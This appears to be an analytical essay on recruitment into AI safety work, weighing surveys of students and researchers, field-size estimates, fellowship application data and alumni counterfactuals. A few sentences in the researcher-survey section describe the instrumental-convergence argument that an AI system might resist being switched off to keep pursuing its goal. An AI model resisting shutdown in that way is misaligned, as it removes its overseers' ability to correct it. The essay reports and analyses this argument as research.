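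Students also described their biggest concerns about generative AI in their own words. This is a harder test, because the question didn't mention extinction. Job loss came up 44 times, overreliance on AI 17 times and misinformation 16 times. Extinction came up 9 times, although around 110 students had agreed that preventing it should be a global priority. More students may have known the argument, since many seem to have left the question blank and it covered only their biggest concerns. Still, the answers suggest that few students were thinking about extinction when asked about AI, a year after the open letters.

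Students who had taken a computer science class on AI agreed with the extinction statement more often than those who hadn't. If the two groups held the same views, a difference this large would appear by chance in only about 1 in 200 such surveys. The class may have taught them something, or students who already took AI seriously may have been more likely to enrol.

Harvard is also a poor place to measure what students learn from the news alone. Two of the survey's four authors belonged to the AI Safety Student Team, a campus group that helped run the survey, so at least some students had already encountered outreach. Computer science students were also overrepresented in the sample, which probably raised awareness further.

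More recent figures cover young adults in general, including many who are not students. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, 89 per cent of the 213 respondents aged 18 to 29 had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, more than in any older group. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) reports that in Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 55 per cent in 2026. By 2026, 73 per cent of under-30s feared that AI would reduce the number of jobs. As at Harvard two years earlier, worried young people were more likely to be thinking about jobs than about the end of the world.

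### AI researchers

AI researchers are probably the people most likely to have heard the argument for existential risk, but many don't treat it as their main worry. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed almost 100,000 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent of answers to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. The paper appeared in March 2026, but the researchers answered in June and July 2024, so their answers can't show the effect of later events.

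The 3 per cent figure may understate how many researchers take catastrophe seriously. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, and some of them may have had catastrophe in mind. More importantly, the question allowed only one main worry. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at one in ten and still worry most about misinformation, which is already doing harm. AI Impacts has asked researchers for probabilities instead, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40 per cent gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10 per cent chance. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.) O'Donovan and colleagues object that such surveys treat researchers as if they had special powers of prediction. The objection is reasonable, but asking researchers for their main worry doesn't show how likely they think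 catastrophe is. Neither question tests whether people know the argument for AI risk.

Field came closer to measuring knowledge. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and received 111 replies. The respondents rated their familiarity with several ideas from AI safety on a five-step scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table shows the share who chose one of the two lowest steps, meaning they had at most heard of the idea.

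| Idea | What it means | At most heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | How to get AI systems to pursue what people intend | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | How to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Systems with very different goals would share some sub-goals, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

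Instrumental convergence matters most here, because the argument for catastrophe depends on it. A system can resist people without hating them, simply because it can't achieve its goal once somebody has switched it off. According to Field's abstract, only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of the idea, but the detailed results show that 21 per cent knew it fairly well or better. Even so, the experts were less familiar with it than with Markov random fields, a specialised statistical tool that 41 per cent had never heard of or had only heard of.

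The response rate was about 10 per cent, and people already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. About 9 per cent of the sample were safety researchers, most of whom Field had contacted through an AI safety fellowship. The typical machine learning researcher therefore probably knew less than the table implies. But people can know an idea without knowing its name. Just over half of the experts agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

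### Ignorance or disagreement?

A book or talk could still have a large effect on researchers who have never heard the argument, but little effect on those who, like Dylan Matthews in 2015, have heard it and found it unconvincing.

Field thinks ignorance explains much of the scepticism, because the experts who knew least about safety ideas were also the least concerned. For example, 41 per cent of those less familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15 per cent of those who knew the idea well or fairly well. But most of the correlations are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Even this correlation may arise partly because people who worry about AI have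 more reason to read about it.

He also ran a small experiment. Each participant read one of four short texts (three warnings about advanced technology and an ordinary news article about AI) and rated the same beliefs before and after. Views shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the argument, because only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, and a short extract is a poor substitute for a semester's course.

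Some of the written answers clearly came from people who had considered the danger and rejected it. One of Field's respondents doubted that neural networks could ever produce AGI. Another respondent, quoted by O'Donovan and colleagues, mentioned a rogue superintelligence but worried more about how people would use far less intelligent systems. Introductory material wouldn't settle these disagreements, which are about the technology or about priorities.

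People can also take the problem seriously without being very worried about it. In Field's survey, 77 per cent of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Since these add up to 120 per cent, at least roughly a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both. They might join a safety project because the problem interests them or the salary is good, without first becoming as worried as the people running it.

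### Do people know there is a field to join?

None of these surveys reports a question about whether people know that AI safety is a possible career or how to start one. In Field's results, two thirds of the machine learning researchers knew at least a little about the alignment problem, and it is hard to learn about a research problem without realizing that somebody works on it. By early 2025 it was therefore probably common for such researchers to know that the field existed, but their answers don't show whether they knew of any jobs in it.

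The guess is harder to extend to students. At Harvard, AI had changed how 55 per cent of respondents thought about their careers, and around 45 per cent feared that it would damage their career plans. Over half wanted more classes on AI's future impact, but Hirabayashi and colleagues noted that the university offered very few. A student who wanted to learn more could easily have found little in the official curriculum, even if the campus safety group was happy to help.

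A better survey would ask computer science students to name an organisation that works to prevent AI catastrophe, and then ask what they would do first if they wanted a job there. It shouldn't list possible answers, because students would learn the names from the list.

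## Did public attention bring more people into the field?

Even without a survey of who knows that AI safety is a possible career, we can count the people who work in the field or apply to join it. The field employs far more people than it did in 2022, and its best-known training programme receives several times as many applications. Public attention is one obvious explanation among several. Having many applicants also makes each additional one less valuable.

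### The size of the field

The usual figures come from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which estimates that the field had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Technical research grew from 300 to 600, and non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, grew from 100 to 500. If these estimates are right, the field grew by about 40 per cent a year, with technical work growing by 26 per cent and non-technical work by 71 per cent.

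To get these numbers, he listed the organisations he knew of, 70 technical and 49 non-technical. He looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then guessed how many people at each worked full time on safety. This should work well for a small non-profit but less well for a large company, where many people work on safety part time. He put Google DeepMind at 30, but a commenter thought its safety team had more than 40. He also missed some organisations and counted Apart Research twice.

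His graphs can't show whether hiring sped up after ChatGPT, because he assumed that each organisation had always been as big as it is now. His model gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in every year since it was founded in 2010, so anyone it hired in 2023 would be counted from 2010. The graphs therefore mostly show when organisations were founded. On that measure, technical safety work began to grow quickly around 2020, well before the public took an interest. Non-technical work began to grow faster around 2023, although a straight line fits its whole history fairly well.

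Comparing his 2022 estimate with his 2025 estimate avoids this problem, but the later list includes more organisations, and some of the apparent newcomers were probably already at work in 2022 without his knowing about them. A commenter noticed that his figures for past years keep going up. In 2022 he estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and by 2025 he had raised that to more than 100, partly because of the longer list and partly because of the assumption about constant staff. The commenter suggested that he might still be missing a third to a half of the field.

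If the trend in his 2022 data had continued, there would have been 484 technical workers in 2025, but he counted 604. The gap could come from faster growth or from the longer list, so it is weak evidence that attention brought more people into technical research. The case is stronger for policy work. The timing fits, and governments that had just discovered AI risk wanted advice about it, which plausibly drew people in. The number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to more than 300 between 2022 and 2025. However, researchers choose these labels themselves, and some may have relabelled their existing work.

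The AI industry also grew quickly over the same period. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, according to figures another commenter quoted. With so many more people learning to build AI, the safety field might have grown even without press coverage of AI risk.

### Applications and places

Applications should respond to public attention faster than the number of jobs does, because anyone can apply. MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs fellows with experienced mentors for about three months, has figures for most of the period.

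| MATS cohort | Applications | Places | Applications per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | 31 | – |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 | 8 |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | – | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 15 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | – | – |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 120 | 18 |

Applications to MATS seem to have risen nearly fivefold in three years, while places doubled. The application figures from 2024 onwards come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, part of an unsigned analysis of its selection process. The figures for summer 2023 come from Longterm Wiki, an aggregator, and may use a different definition of an application.

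The rise in applications doesn't follow the news closely. Between the summers of 2024 and 2025, when press interest in AI risk had declined, applications grew by 23 per cent. They grew by another 52 per cent the following year, but everyone in the summer 2026 pool had applied by early May, before the break-in at Hugging Face and the alarm that September. Attention could still have caused the growth after a delay. A student who first worried about AI in 2023 might need two or three years of study before applying for a research fellowship.

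Some of these applications came from people who had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* puts them at about 26 per cent of the summer 2026 pool. That leaves 1,633 first-time applicants, more than the whole pool of the previous summer, so repeat attempts can't explain the growth. First-time applicants to MATS aren't necessarily new to the field, though. Many people also apply to several programmes at once, so adding up applications across programmes would count them several times.

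Other programmes also expanded. Pivotal, another research fellowship, went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. SPAR, which arranges three-month research projects with remote mentors, offered 46 projects in spring 2025, according to *Apply now to SPAR*, and more than 130 a year later, according to *SPAR Spring 2026*. Its most popular project in autumn 2025 drew 249 applications, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*.

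BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, reports in *Course portfolio vision* that it trained about 5,000 people between its founding in 2022 and 2025. It reports in *Technical AI Safety* that the total had passed 10,000 by June 2026, so it may have trained as many people in about a year as in the previous three. The earlier total includes people who studied biosecurity, and the later one may also include people who took much shorter courses, since BlueDot now offers a two-hour introduction.

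Selective programmes do lead to jobs. MATS reports that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. More than 40 per cent of the first cohort of Anthropic's own fellowship joined the company full time. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* gives career data on more than 600 alumni of various fellowships, but does not show how many remain in the field after one, two or three years.

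Fellowships as a whole probably can't match MATS's success rate. By a rough estimate, research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. If three quarters of them took jobs in the field, it would have to more than double within about a year. Some fellows attend more than one programme, and others already have jobs to return to, but many newly trained people will probably compete for few jobs.

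### Why the rise in applications has several possible causes

The number of people who apply to MATS doesn't tell us how many applied because of public attention. One student might read a frightening article, join her university's AI safety group, take a BlueDot course and then apply. Another might never have thought about AI until the same group offered him free pizza and a book. Their applications would look similar, even though public attention may have been essential to the first and irrelevant to the second.

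Outreach programs reached more people during these years. BlueDot's courses grew, and more than 500,000 people now subscribe to the newsletter of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. The capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, works mostly on AI and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. These efforts would have produced more applicants even without news coverage of extinction risk.

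MATS also became better known and more attractive. Its alumni have published well-known papers and founded organisations. It offers a stipend of $19,200, free housing and $24,000 worth of computing, which would appeal to many students who are only moderately worried about AI. It added policy and other tracks to its technical ones. For summer 2026 it also replaced separate reviews by each group of mentors with a central review, and deliberately let many people through the first stage. Any of these changes could have encouraged more people to apply, so the jump to 2,210 is especially hard to attribute to the news.

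The limited evidence on how applicants found MATS points to outreach and personal contacts. In 2023 it advertised mainly by word of mouth and through the field's own forums, courses and job boards, and its fellows generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities. For that summer's programme it also tried Twitter and Robert Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels, but staff had not seen a massive influx from them before applications closed. This was only months after ChatGPT appeared, which may have been too early to expect a wave of self-directed newcomers. The programme's form also asked "How did you hear about us?", so an applicant could truthfully answer "LessWrong" even if a magazine cover had led her there.

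Programmes could learn more by asking every first-time applicant separately when and how they first heard of AI risk, the field and the programme. If programmes used the same wording each year and shared anonymous identifiers, they could count each person once, however many applications that person submitted. The answers still wouldn't prove causation, because people misremember and most have several influences.

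The alarm of September 2026 is a better test because public attention jumped within days, and outreach organisations can't double their staff or open new university groups that quickly. A sharp rise in course sign-ups that month, especially from people with no earlier contact with the field, would be good evidence that attention brings people in. Researchers would need to follow up a year or two later to see whether those people stayed. To measure the effect of outreach, a funder could support new groups at some universities a year before others, in random order, and compare how many students from each university apply to programmes that students at all of them could find.

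### What does one more applicant add?

Suppose outreach persuades one more student to apply to MATS, and she wins a place. If the number of places is fixed, somebody else loses one. Let a be the usefulness of her work, m the usefulness of what the displaced applicant would have done with the place, and d the usefulness of what that person does for the field without it. If the student would otherwise have stayed out of the field, then:

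Gain = a − m + d

In an invented example, she contributes 1 unit and the applicant she displaces would have contributed 0.9. If that applicant gives up, the field gains only 0.1. If the applicant finds another way in and contributes 0.6, the field gains 0.7. If the programme adds a place for her, nobody is displaced and the field gains the full 1. In the recruitment formula, this effect belongs in v1 and v0.

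Most additional applicants won't get in. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 126 offers to 2,203 applicants in summer 2026, a rate of 5.7 per cent. (This total is slightly lower than the table's because it leaves out duplicate forms.) If the number of places is fixed, an outreach programme that sends MATS a hundred more applicants of ordinary quality might change who gets about five of the places and barely improve the cohort.

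Applicants who narrowly miss out seem to be nearly as good as those who get in. Mentors ranked 189 applicants as people they would consider taking. Of these, 126 received offers and 63 went on the waiting list.

Selection is also imprecise. MATS (2026) found that the information on applicants' forms explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Coding test scores predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. Some applicants who narrowly missed a place would presumably have done better than some who got one. But mentors rate only the people they accept, so these results don't show that people picked at random from the 2,203 applicants would have done equally well.

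If having more applicants let programmes choose much better people, the quality of fellows should have improved. But mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2025–26, while the number of applications ranged from 878 to 1,454. Mentors may rate each cohort against what they have come to expect, or programmes may have used their extra applicants to fill extra places at the old standard. A commenter replying on Pivotal's behalf under *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* guessed that, across the field over about two years, the best applicants had probably become more exceptional, but the standard for the last person admitted had stayed about the same because places had grown along with interest.

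If that guess is right, the extra applicants mattered mainly because the number of places grew. MATS's acceptance rate fell from about 13 per cent in summer 2023 to under 6 per cent in 2026, but it took twice as many people each summer. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* also announced a move to three cohorts a year in 2026.

Good applicants can cause a programme to grow. The Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for experienced professionals who want to move into AI safety, had more than 700 applications for its first cohort. In *Lateral Workshop applications*, Jacob, an organiser, says that the quality of the applicants persuaded the team to accept more people than it had planned. No single applicant caused the expansion, but if a hundred more good applicants lead an organiser to add twenty places, each accounts on average for a fifth of a place. That is far more than the calculation with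 fixed places allows.

The gain also depends on what displaced people do next. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) describes "near misses", people whom programmes would have accepted with more room, and argues that discouragement may drive some of them out of the field. The argument rests on its author's personal experience and a collection of rejection letters, so the worry is reasonable but unquantified.

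Some evidence suggests that rejected applicants keep trying. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 15.2 per cent of returning MATS applicants and 6.2 per cent of first-time ones. The returners may have improved, or only the stronger ones may have tried again. A displaced MATS applicant may also take a place at Pivotal, displacing someone who then goes to SPAR. The field then loses only what the last person in the chain would have contributed, and loses nothing if the chain ends at a place that would have stayed empty. So the number of applicants to one famous fellowship may make its fellows seem more replaceable than they are.

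### Which people are scarce?

Employers complain of shortages while programmes turn away most of their applicants. Both can be justified, because employers lack particular kinds of people. In 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who ran leading organisations in the field. Its *Survey results* lists the hardest people to find as chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understood AI. The survey was small, its respondents described their own needs, and 80,000 Hours encourages people to take such jobs. But respondents who only wanted to attract more of the usual applicants would not have given these answers.

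In the MATS pool, by contrast, 1,683 of the 2,203 applicants in summer 2026 chose the track for experimental research on AI systems and 445 chose policy and strategy. Applicants could choose more than one track. Competition was still tougher in policy, with about 26 applicants for each offer, compared with about 16 in experimental research. This suggests that many people would like to work in AI policy, and that the shortage is of people who have already worked in policy. The leaders thought one to three years of that experience was plenty.

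Senior researchers are also scarce, because junior researchers need supervision. AI tools have made the shortage worse by taking over some of the work beginners used to do, so employers want people who can direct a project from the start. A lack of willing mentors does not seem to have been the main limit at MATS. For summer 2025, it received applications from 115 prospective mentors and used 57, though some of the others may not have been suitable. But after the fellowship, someone has to supervise the fellow every day for years, a much larger commitment than a weekly meeting over one summer.

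Outreach may therefore still add nearly one person to the field for each experienced civil servant it brings in, but it adds much less for each additional computer science student unless that student is exceptional. Public attention could help bring in either group. The Lateral Workshop's 700 applications suggest that many experienced people are now interested, although, as with MATS, it isn't clear what first interested them.

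Some people in the field expect a large increase in funding to change this balance. Donors connected with Anthropic may soon have large sums to give away, and a more worried public may persuade governments and foundations to spend more. They argue that once money is plentiful, the field will be short of good people and projects to spend it on. Outreach and training produce those people, but take time. Some of the benefits also compound, as when a fellow later becomes a mentor. They conclude that the field should start recruiting before the money arrives.

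More money would make applicants less replaceable. If donors paid for another hundred fellowships, a newcomer would be less likely to take someone else's place. But people who have already applied would benefit first. MATS could offer places to the 63 people on its waiting list before anyone ran another introductory talk. New money makes first-contact outreach more valuable only after programmes have accepted the good applicants they now reject, or if it pays for work that those applicants can't do.

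Money also can't create jobs without people to distribute it and manage the new staff. Only an estimated 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, and they already miss promising opportunities because they lack time. If donations doubled next year, a capable grantmaker or research manager would be very valuable, because each could make it possible to hire several others. Most junior researchers would benefit from the extra money only as fast as organisations could find people to supervise them.

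## Would the people whom outreach reached have come anyway?

Nobody can observe what a safety researcher would be doing now if she had never joined a reading group, so most funders and programmes ask her. She knows more about her own life than anyone else does, but her answer is still a guess.

### What people in the field credit

In 2020 and again in 2023, Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team asked this question of a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff at research, policy and training organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Bergal (2026) published the main results of the 2023 survey in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. She works on the team and wrote the article partly to persuade more people to take up capacity-building.

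Respondents listed the four influences they thought had mattered most to their careers. The team gave them no list to choose from, and some named influences unconnected to any organisation, such as a partner or curiosity. Even so, 60 per cent of the 329 respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20 per cent named 80,000 Hours and 12 per cent named effective altruism's EAG and EAGx conferences. Another 11 per cent named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn that AI could end humanity. Only six people named MATS, and five named the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course.

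Bergal says the answers mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, so most respondents had probably chosen their path before ChatGPT appeared. The survey therefore measures the effect of outreach when few people had heard of AI risk, and the same university groups may have more or less effect now. She also thinks that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that people now more often come across it directly.

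The sample also favoured the team's grantees. The team found some respondents through organisations that do capacity-building, and someone found through a university group is more likely than most to credit one. Respondents knew that a funder was asking, which may have brought its grantees to mind. The team was also assessing its own grants, so it had reason to welcome a high number. Bergal lists most of these problems herself and says the team tries to correct for some of them when it uses the data. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the survey as evidence that such work succeeds, but 80,000 Hours is not neutral, since it is one of the team's grantees and came second in the survey.

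Even with a perfect sample, influence would not be the same as counterfactual value. Suppose a student reads Yudkowsky, joins a university group, goes to a conference and gets advice from 80,000 Hours, and later lists all four as influences. If any two of them would have been enough, she would still have entered the field had one been missing. But if each led to the next, she would not have entered it without all four. Each could then correctly be credited with her career, but a funder who added up those credits would count one career four times. The 60 per cent figure is compatible with either case, so it can't be used to estimate the counterfactual share.

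The survey also can't be used to estimate p0, the chance of entering the field without outreach. That would require data on people whom outreach didn't reach, including those who went into other careers.

### Knowing the risk but not the field

Bergal also asked nine people whose work she rates highly how they came to do it, though she admits to some cherry-picking. Their histories show what outreach gave them, and so which parts of it news coverage could replace, but not how often outreach matters.

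Max Nadeau decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that somebody ought to make sure it went well, but he didn't know anyone was working on this. At Harvard he met people from the AI safety community, and he describes going from a vague sense that he might want to do something to "oh, there are already people working on this issue". In 2022 he went to a retreat in California, where a researcher offered him a teaching job at a machine learning bootcamp. He stayed for six weeks instead of the three days he had planned. He then interned at Redwood Research and later took a job at Coefficient Giving.

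A student with the same worry in 2026 could learn that safety researchers exist from front-page coverage of one who had just resigned from Anthropic. So public attention could now replace part of what outreach did for Nadeau. It couldn't replace the retreat, which he calls "extremely random" and credits with greatly accelerating his career.

Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, had known about LessWrong since he was 14. He expected to go into finance and thought AI safety was "kind of weird and vague". In his second year at Cambridge, he had a call with 80,000 Hours, which encouraged him to gather information instead of waiting until he was certain. It also put him in touch with people in the field, some of whom he already knew but hadn't felt able to approach. More news coverage wouldn't have given Nanda any information he lacked, although it might have made the work seem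 less weird.

Julian Hazell, who makes grants on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, writes that he "probably would've eventually found my way into AI governance work regardless", but a career grant and a fellowship got him there much faster. Catherine Brewer, also at Coefficient Giving, thinks that friends at Oxford who were already interested in AI safety led her to take it seriously perhaps six months sooner. The effect in such cases is how many months or years sooner people came, which hardly anyone has asked them. Hazell would count as no effect in a survey of whether people would have come anyway, but as a complete success in a survey of important influences. Nadeau, Hazell and Brewer all work for Coefficient Giving, and their stories support the case for its grants.

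Nadeau's ignorance of the field was common at the time. Before ChatGPT, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed nearly 100 AI researchers, and only 39 per cent had heard of AI alignment, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*. By early 2025, two thirds of the experts in Field's survey knew at least a little about it. Awareness almost certainly rose, though the two samples are too different to measure the increase.

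People who were already interested could be just as badly informed about what help existed. In early 2021, AI Safety Support, a small non-profit, surveyed people who were considering the field. One of the people behind the survey later estimated from memory, in a comment, that 20 to 70 per cent of them wanted help that already existed without their knowing it, which is a very wide range. About half of the respondents seem to have come from Robert Miles's YouTube audience, so they would already have heard the argument about AI risk. People like them can hear that argument again in the news without learning where to apply.

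### What an introduction changes

Another approach is to survey people before and after they hear the argument. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections for another 35 with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports surveys of the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, although 61 per cent gave the same answer both times.

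| How much they had heard before | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The people who knew least changed their views most, as you would expect if public attention weakens the effect of outreach. But nearly all of the decline is among people who had already heard more than a moderate amount. Between those who had heard a little and those who had heard a moderate amount, the change drops only from 12 points to 10, and with groups of 15 and 31 people, that difference could easily be chance. Someone who reads ordinary news coverage has probably heard a moderate amount at most. On these figures, a talk like this one would persuade that reader almost as much as it would have before the coverage.

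The fall among experts means very little, because it comes from two people. The familiarity ratings are also unreliable, because attendees gave them only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed their view of how much they had known. Attendees chose their estimates from seven ranges, so moving one range near the middle counts as a 20-point change. Someone who has just heard a speaker argue that everyone will die may also feel some pressure to move toward his view, even in an anonymous poll.

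Only one of the 89 had heard nothing about the argument before. So by 2026 even an introductory public lecture was almost nobody's first contact with it, at least among people who would choose to spend an evening on a book with that title. They also weren't typical recruits, since thirteen were retired and only four were undergraduates. Neither survey included a question about careers, and the answers were anonymous, so nobody can find out later whether any of the 89 changed jobs.

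Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, reports a bigger effect from much less effort. He had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about AI risk. Twenty were his friends and relatives, and the other 80 were people he paid through the research site Prolific, at a total cost of $125.71. The whole exercise took them three minutes on average, and 79 per cent said it had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks.

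His method explains much of that result. He didn't measure readers' concern beforehand, but asked at the end whether the reading had changed it. The possible answers included three degrees of "more concerned" and only one "less concerned". Nobody read an unrelated text for comparison. Field, who did measure beliefs before and after, found no clear shift. Field's readers were mostly machine learning experts, who may be harder to persuade, but asking people whether you have just persuaded them is also likely to overstate the effect.

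Of Wilson's four texts, the most effective was a story in which humans gradually lose control to AI systems, and the least effective explained how systems take goals literally and acquire useful sub-goals. Differences this large would appear by chance nearly one time in five, so an organiser doesn't yet have good reason to drop the technical explanation. Wilson wanted to find out how to build a mass movement, and he didn't ask anybody about working in the field.

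### Interest without much change of plan

Two students at the University of British Columbia did ask about careers. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes how Lucy and Josh set up a group there in autumn 2024, well after the open letters and summits. The university had more than 60,000 students and a strong computer science department, but no visible AI safety community. They hoped to get one to three students really excited. More than 50 people came to their launch event, 58 applied for the introductory course, and over 150 joined the group's online chat in the first year.

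So plenty of students were interested, but two years of publicity had not led any of them to start a group. N in the formula was large from the first week. The founders themselves acted only after organisers of other groups gave them the idea at a three-day workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area.

After the first and last sessions of the course, participants rated their agreement with the statement that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average was 3.41 from 22 people after the first session and 3.69 from 16 people after the last. The median was 3.5 both times. Josh had expected the arguments to change many students' plans, because students often choose careers with little thought. He concluded that the course had at best a modest effect.

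Even the small rise may not be real. If the six people missing from the second survey had started with an average of about 2.7, their absence would account for the rise even if nobody changed their mind. It seems likely enough that the people who dropped out were the least interested.

However, an average is a poor way to detect rare changes. If one of the 16 had moved from 3 to 5 and then spent thirty years in the field, the average would have risen by only about 0.13. The founders know of roughly seven former participants who now work actively in AI safety, a high proportion of the around 50 people who took part in the group's programmes. Lucy and Josh guess that the group helped cause at least some of these decisions, though some of the seven may already have been heading into the field.

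Josh suggests several reasons why the interest led to so little action. Paid positions looked few and competitive, and no senior person at the university and no organisation in the city could show students a way in. Some had families or finances that ruled out an uncertain career. Others didn't believe strongly enough in the danger to train for months without pay. The group had also welcomed people worried about bias and deepfakes, who outnumbered those worried about extinction. Only two people came to a small project competition, probably because the organisers held it in the week before final exams.

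Most of these obstacles remain after someone has read about AI risk in the news. If these obstacles are typical, attention has raised the number of interested students by more than it has raised p0. But p1 hasn't obviously risen either, because an introductory course doesn't remove the obstacles.

### What alumni think they would have done

Programmes are better placed to study this question than surveys of the general public, because they know who took part and can find out what those people did next. BlueDot Impact traced 342 people who took its alignment course in early 2022 and found that 123 of them were working more or less full time on AI safety, compared with 18 when the course began.

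That leaves 105 who entered afterwards. Of these, 20 had expressed no interest in a career in AI safety when they applied, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans. They said the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better work in them.

If all 20 came because of the course and all 85 would have come anyway, the counterfactual share is 19 per cent. The real share could be higher, since many people plan to change careers and never do. It could also be lower, because ChatGPT appeared between the application forms and the follow-up. Someone with no interest in January 2022 might have changed her mind because of the chatbots and headlines of 2023, but in a comparison of plans with outcomes, her change would be attributed to the course.

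An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams, used a similar method and estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of participants plausibly became researchers who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. The figure for BlueDot's course is similar, at 20 out of 342, or about 6 per cent. The agreement is reassuring, but both estimates depend on somebody's judgement about which participants were already heading into the field. The assessors warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested, some of whom may not have needed it.

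Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety course, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because they already care about the subject, so "you'll never know the counterfactual". Thomas-Walters (2026) quotes this remark in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an article about how programmes could find out the counterfactual.

A more recent estimate of BlueDot's impact rests on an assumption about how many of its students would have joined the field anyway. According to 80,000 Hours, the courses had reached more than 7,000 people by 2026, and nearly 1,000 of them had full-time roles in AI safety. On this estimate, if BlueDot made each of those 1,000 only about 10 per cent more likely to join, it deserves credit for nearly 100 careers. Nobody has measured the 10 per cent. The 1,000 is also surprising, because McAleese estimated that the whole field had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025.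 Either the field is much larger than he thought, or BlueDot counts jobs more broadly, or many of its students already worked in AI safety when they took a course.

MATS has published more about people who joined after ChatGPT. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 24 per cent of that winter's scholars might otherwise have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13 per cent might have done it with one. Another 21 per cent might have worked at a technology company on something else, and 13 per cent might have taken classes. Scholars could give several answers, so between 24 and 37 per cent might have done alignment research that winter without MATS. The share who would have entered the field eventually could be much larger, since someone who took classes that winter could still have applied for a safety job later.

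*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) reports an earlier survey in which alumni judged how MATS had affected their publications. Seventy-eight per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Those two words cover everything from slight doubt to near certainty, and a researcher who didn't write one paper might have written another. Ten per cent said MATS brought publication forward by more than six months, 14 per cent said it did so by one to six months, and 8 per cent thought it had made their work much better.

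Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, points out that 30 per cent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have found their way into alignment research anyway, so what MATS reports as its own effect may instead reflect whom it selects. This is a serious possibility, but being willing to do a fellowship unpaid doesn't get anyone a mentor or a job, and Neel Nanda was heading for a career in finance even though he had known about the subject since he was 14.

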